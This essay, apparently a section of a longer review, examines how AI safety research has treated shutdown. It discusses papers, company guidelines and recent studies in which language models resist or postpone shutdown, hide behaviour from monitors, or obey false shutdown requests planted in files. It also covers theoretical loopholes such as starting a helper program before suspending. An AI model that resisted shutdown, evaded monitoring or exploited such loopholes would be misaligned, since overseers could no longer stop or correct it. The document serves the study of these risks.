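In 2021, Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the 2016 paper's authors, published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Hendrycks and Carlini. They called it "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" and set out four areas for research. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks, monitoring means spotting hazards, and alignment means getting systems to pursue the right objectives. External safety covers dangers around the system, such as insecure software or leaders who make poor decisions.

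The older problems are still recognisable in the new list, though not all of them kept a heading.

| Problem in 2016 | Nearest counterpart in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | "Unintended consequences", under alignment |
| Reward hacking | "Proxy gaming", under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | Spread across honest outputs, under monitoring, and checking claims that people can't verify quickly, under proxy gaming |
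| Safe exploration | A remark about teaching systems to respect constraints, citing *Trial without Error* |
| Distributional shift | Rare and extreme events, under robustness, and anomaly detection, under monitoring |

Much of the new material covers subjects that the 2016 paper had set aside as security or abuse, such as attackers planting hidden triggers in a model. Other additions reflect progress since 2016, especially large models with abilities their designers didn't expect.

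This paper has no heading for shutdown either. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to the subject near the end of their discussion of unintended consequences, where they note that systems sometimes develop unintended instrumental goals, "such as self-preservation or power-seeking". An instrumental goal is one that helps with nearly any other goal, as staying switched on helps a robot to carry boxes. They cite *The Off-Switch Game* for self-preservation and a paper by Turner and others for power-seeking. They suggest that researchers try to reduce and detect such goals, and refer readers to their advice on finding hidden abilities in models.

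The same paragraph recommends agents that prefer reversible actions and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear, which is the side-effects problem from 2016. Schulman and Steinhardt therefore did later co-write a text that groups resistance to shutdown with side effects, more plainly than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did. That text is weak evidence of what they thought in 2016, since they had two new co-authors and five more years of research to draw on. The heading is also broad enough to cover social media that addicts its users and the pollution caused by earlier technologies.

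Unlike the 2016 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues scored each problem from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability, and these scores help to explain the brief treatment of shutdown. Unintended consequences got two for importance, three for neglect and one for tractability. A one for tractability means that even a large research effort probably wouldn't achieve much yet, either because the ideas aren't clear enough or because the work needs much more advanced systems. Anomaly detection got three for both importance and tractability. The scores apply to whole headings, so they don't show what anyone thought of shutdown in particular. But they fit the earlier explanation that the systems of the time seemed too simple to make shutdown a pressing research problem.

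The 2021 paper discusses correction in more depth, mainly as a question of knowing when to step in. People who monitor a system may "cede too much control" if they can't tell when to trust it and when to override it. Better estimates of a model's uncertainty would help them decide. Detectors for unusual behaviour could trigger a fail-safe or show when somebody should stop the agent. The paper addresses only indirectly whether the agent would let them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hide its behaviour simply because that wins more human approval. They mention simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while a monitor was checking them, and Volkswagen's cars, which were built to pass emissions tests they would otherwise have failed. A system that can hide its behaviour this way could avoid shutdown without resisting it, because people would see no reason to stop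 it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Amodei and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, which published *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about how its Claude models should think and behave. Anthropic treats the document as its final authority on the subject and intends its other guidance and training to agree with it. In January 2026 it replaced a 2023 version that was mostly a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, with contributing to it. Its passage on oversight is therefore a company position, and can't be attributed to Amodei or Olah just because they co-founded the company.

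That passage is in the chapter *Being Broadly Safe*. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over being ethical in general, at least during the current period of AI development. It explains that this means not "actively undermining appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", for example when they tell a system to stop what it is doing. Anthropic adds that a good person in Claude's position would accept not undermining oversight in this way, and that this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

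In the passage, Anthropic asks Claude to tolerate correction but not necessarily to assist it, which is the minimum under the 2015 definition of corrigibility. Like Nayebi, Anthropic ranks deference to people above everything else, but it explains the ranking in prose, where Nayebi enforces it with numerical weights. Anthropic's appeal to what a good person would do is unlike anything in the off-switch literature. Soares and colleagues tried to design an agent's incentives so that it would have no reason to resist, whereas Anthropic gives Claude reasons not to resist and hopes that training will make them Claude's own. Christiano's essay is probably the closest to this approach, since it also relies on what the agent cares about rather than on a carefully balanced payoff.

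OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Several of the six authors have worked at OpenAI, including Schulman, Christiano and Amodei, but OpenAI's announcement of the current version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists no authors, so there is no good reason to attribute any of the Spec to them. OpenAI published this version on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The update added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

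On that description, OpenAI asks for cooperation, while Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine. The difference may not mean much, because a news summary in another language is a poor guide to exact wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one line by line and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For shutdown, a difficult case might be an order to stop halfway through a task that is dangerous to abandon, like the robot holding a heavy box.

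Both companies limit whose orders count. Anthropic writes of "appropriately sanctioned" humans. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had faced the same issue in their example of the toddler in the self-driving car. Their robot decides whether to defer to a person by estimating how rational that person is. The companies instead use the person's role, which is easier to check and doesn't let a confident model dismiss an authorised person as mistaken.

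Both documents affect a model's behaviour only through training, so neither works like an off-switch. Anthropic's training method descends from the feedback research. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the constitution to produce training examples and to rank a model's responses. A ranking based on the constitution should put a response that complies with an instruction to stop above one that proposes to get around it. Developers thus use feedback to teach models to accept correction, as they do for other behaviours, and this training has the same weaknesses, including its dependence on whoever or whatever judges the responses.

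Both companies admit that their training may not fully work. Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to report where it doesn't. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec and that it is looking for new ways to train them.

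## Was it a mistake to give shutdown no place of its own?

Without a separate heading for shutdown, the paper's list of problems was incomplete, but there is little evidence that this did much harm. The best argument for calling it a mistake is that shutdown becomes a serious problem only in systems more capable than those of 2016, so researchers who learn mainly from existing systems may discover it too late. Recent tests of language models give that argument some support. They also fit Amodei's expectation that researchers would be better equipped to study such problems once they appeared.

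### Can weak systems teach the right lessons?

In a talk at Google, transcribed in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the institute's executive director, Nate Soares, explained why shutdown gets harder as systems improve. His example was the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia*. The broom scores 1 point if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Even with this seemingly modest goal, a broom that maximises its expected score never has a reason to stop. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can still fetch more water in case there is a leak. Being switched off would lower its expected score, so a broom that understood this would have a reason to prevent it.

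An obvious fix is to add a suspend button that changes the broom's goal. The broom scores 1 point for a full cauldron when the button is off, and 1 point for being suspended when it is on. Suppose the broom estimates a 95% chance of filling the cauldron and a 99% chance of suspending itself. Its expected score is then 0.99 if somebody presses the button and 0.95 if nobody does, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. If the two chances were swapped, it would have a reason to keep people away from the button. Soares added that the broom might exploit any loophole in the definition of "suspended". For instance, before stopping, it might start a second program to fill the cauldron.

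Utility indifference would make the two outcomes equal by subtracting 0.04 from the score for being suspended. Soares described the weakness of this fix in a new way, saying that the corrected broom acts as if there were no chance of anyone pressing the button. It won't tamper with the button, but it will accept an update that deletes the button's code as unused, or build helpers that ignore the button.

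A broom too simple to predict the effect of being switched off would show none of these problems, however often people tested it. Soares gave two engineering comparisons to explain why experience with weaker systems might mislead. Rockets and aeroplanes both depend on materials and aerodynamics, but rockets fail far more often because they are under greater stress and small faults do more damage. Engineers can repair a space probe's software from the ground only while the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs repairs all work. The second comparison fits an off-switch especially well, because people can learn from an AI system's other mistakes as long as they can stop and change it, but they may get no chance to learn from a failure of the switch.

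Soares did not aim this argument at *Concrete Problems*, which he recommended at the end of the talk as "a great paper". MIRI's July 2016 newsletter had also called it a "very promising" research agenda. But MIRI doesn't seem to have thought that the paper covered shutdown. In a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, Rob Bensinger of MIRI (2016) listed signs that outsiders were working on problems MIRI cared about. He noted "some overlap" with the paper and gave wireheading as his example. For outside interest in corrigibility, he pointed to Stuart Russell's group and to joint work by DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's own machine learning agenda that year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), had a heading that covered incentives to avoid shutdown.

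In the same session, Soares said he expected academia and industry to neglect a few important kinds of research by default. He didn't name them, so shutdown is only a plausible candidate. He also said he disagreed with Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, about how hard it would be to align AI systems without a sound theory of how they reason.

Amodei answered this kind of worry, in the interview that Conn published, by arguing for learning through trial and error. Theory without experiments had been slow. Soares told his audience at Google that the state of the art on suspend buttons was a paper he had co-written, a related result by Orseau and Armstrong, and "not a lot more".

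This reply doesn't fully answer the space-probe comparison, because trial and error works only if people can notice a failure and survive it. For shutdown, researchers can often meet both conditions by testing an agent in a closed environment and keeping control of the computer it runs on. But a capable agent might recognise the test and behave differently in use, and practice on systems too weak to recognise a test wouldn't reveal this problem.

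### People who could not or did not stop the machine

Another criticism is that the 2016 paper looked for the causes of accidents in the wrong place. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the 2016 paper's five problems with real failures. Its latest references date from 2020, so it doesn't discuss today's language models.

For safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and US crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, six weeks before *Concrete Problems* appeared, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the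 sky. The driver could have taken over but did nothing. The investigators named overreliance on automation as one cause, and found that the car's steering wheel checks were not an effective way to keep a driver engaged.

Raji and Dobbe call the Tesla driver's ability to override the car "safe interruptibility", citing Orseau and Armstrong. This uses the term loosely, since it describes what an agent learns from being interrupted, but their main point doesn't depend on the label. The driver could have stopped the car, and the crash still happened because the driver didn't try.

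Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over subscribers' privacy. Netflix cancelled a contest after the suit, but Raji and Dobbe doubt it would have compromised so willingly if US law had not given video records unusually strong protection. For scalable oversight, they chose IBM Watson's cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

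Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety research concentrates on what a developer controls, such as the reward function and training. They think this leaves out everyday engineering mistakes, company habits, and people who are affected by a system but have no say in its design. It also leaves out harms that a company knows about and accepts, which are not accidents as "Concrete Problems" uses the word. They want affected communities to have "meaningful forms of dissent".

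This criticism is partly about people's power to contest or stop a deployed system. The woman in Tempe had no way to switch off the car, and Netflix's subscribers could only go to court. But it is not a complaint that the paper neglected shutdown. A section on shutdown in 2016 would presumably have been about whether an agent has a reason to interfere with its off switch. Answering that question would not have helped a driver who had stopped paying attention, or given a pedestrian any control over the car. The same criticism applies to most research on corrigibility.

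Defenders of the paper can reply that it never set out to cover these subjects. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, abuse and policy as related problems and wrote that research on them had "both urgency and great promise". Raji and Dobbe grant that the existing vocabulary describes a range of real failures. The Tesla's confusion of a truck with the sky looks like distributional shift, one of the two problems Raji and Dobbe didn't examine.

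The reply works better for Netflix than for the cars. Both crashes were accidents in the paper's sense, and both involved human oversight, which the paper discusses. But the obstacles it considers, too many checks and too little time, don't include a person who stops watching because the machine seldom needs help. Dobbe renewed the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, evidently thinking the field still hadn't absorbed the point.

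### Why language models don't always stop

Since 2025, several research groups have found that leading language models sometimes fail to shut down when told to, particularly if they have an unfinished task. The largest of these studies, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The main dispute is whether such models are trying to preserve themselves or following the instruction to finish their task too literally.

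In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team blamed ambiguous instructions. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a version of the same task, in which the model was solving maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted only immediate compliance.

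| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown matters more than anything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

In the first two versions, the model had conflicting instructions and no clear priority between them. Once the priority was clear, it complied every time, even when shutdown meant being wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that this was evidence of "accident risk", in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, and not of a model pursuing its own agenda.

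They also found that the model often suspected the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the comments, one of the post's authors compared the model to an escape room player who hears that picking up a key will end the game early. The player might reasonably think the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

No failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. With other wordings, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction to allow it. The DeepMind team also tried those prompts and found them less effective than its own. This may be partly because the DeepMind prompts also explained what the model had to do to comply.

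The two teams agree more than the dispute suggests. Schlatter and colleagues' title attributes shutdown resistance to incomplete tasks, not a wish to survive. The theory of the shutdown problem predicts the same, since the box-carrying robot blocks its switch only so it can keep carrying boxes. A commenter under the DeepMind post similarly argued that an AI can conclude anew in each task that being switched off would get in the way, so it can resist shutdown repeatedly without any lasting desire to stay on.

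The post's author replied that the source of the goal still matters. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can add an instruction that shutdown always comes first, and this should work better as models get better at understanding what people mean. A goal the model acquired in training and carried from task to task would be much harder to override. The commenter thought clear instructions could fix particular cases but doubted that people could foresee and forbid every harmful strategy that happens to be useful.

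*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence for both sides. The evaluation inserted shutdown requests into recordings of real and simulated programming work. It tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests in the three collections. The highest rate for any model in a single collection was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

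These models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. When Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller test without the signature, Fable 5's failure rate in one collection rose from 0% to 23%. But a model that obeys any request to stop is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 and Fable 5 for only one. Much of what looks like resistance to shutdown may therefore be reasonable doubt about who sent the request.

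But suspicion does not explain all the failures, since in recordings of real developers' work, 61% of them came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of these failures, the model said that its task came first. In 18.5% of them, it agreed to stop but then chose the option for postponing shutdown, which looks more like a slip. A model's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

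Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the evidence is far too thin to support predictions of catastrophe. He notes that in Schlatter and colleagues' tests, a model staying on would have caused no serious harm, and that resistance after explicit instructions came largely from one model, Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair objection to drawing large conclusions from one maths test. It is weaker against the modest claim that a sensible instruction to stop sometimes fails, which *ShutdownMod* has since confirmed in other settings.

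The results partly vindicate both sides. The critics were right that giving an AI a task can give it a reason to resist shutdown, and that this would appear in more capable systems. Amodei was also right that researchers would be able to study such problems by experiment. In these tests, simply making the instructions clearer often helped most.

But the critics' deeper worry is a system that understands it can be stopped and acts before anybody tries. *ShutdownMod* can't detect this. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They also tested only goals given to the models in their instructions, not goals a model might have picked up in training. So the results don't settle whether learning from today's systems will be enough.

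### An incomplete list, misdirected effort or delay?

"It was a mistake" could mean that the list was incomplete, that it led researchers to work on the wrong things, or that it delayed work on shutdown. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

The list was incomplete, because work on side effects did not by itself protect an off-switch. But Amodei and colleagues had promised only "a few concrete safety problems", so incompleteness is a weak criticism unless the omission had some effect.

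To show that the list misdirected effort, a critic would need examples of people who would otherwise have studied shutdown, or evidence that the work they did instead was less useful. No such evidence has come to light, and some of the history suggests otherwise. Turner started from the problem of side effects and had built an off-switch test within about a year. The DeepMind experiments suggest that current models accept shutdown mainly because they put following instructions above other goals. Companies train models to follow instructions partly with methods developed from Christiano and Amodei's work on human feedback. But companies also train models to finish tasks, which may be why the models sometimes don't stop.

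Thorstad's argument implies that more attention to shutdown could have had drawbacks. One proposed solution trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before it shuts down, or delay the shutdown and collect 2. An ordinary agent delays and gets 2, while one trained this way chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5. Thorstad thinks it is worth finding out how much agents resist shutdown before accepting such losses. But this criticism applies to one method, and further study of shutdown might have found others with smaller losses.

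Delay is the most plausible of the more serious charges, but it is hard to prove. Judging by the works that Biyani and colleagues cite, theoretical research on shutdown continued after 2016, with new papers in most years. But all ten studies they list that tested leading models for shutdown resistance or similar failures date from December 2024 or later. For most of those eight years, no language model could carry out a long task on its own, so such studies would have had little to test.

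Simpler experiments could have started earlier, and at least one did, in DeepMind's 2017 test worlds. Still, having a heading seems to have attracted researchers to side effects, including Turner. A sixth heading might have done the same for shutdown, which very few researchers studied in 2016. Its absence likely delayed some research, though probably more in small simulations than in tests of language models.
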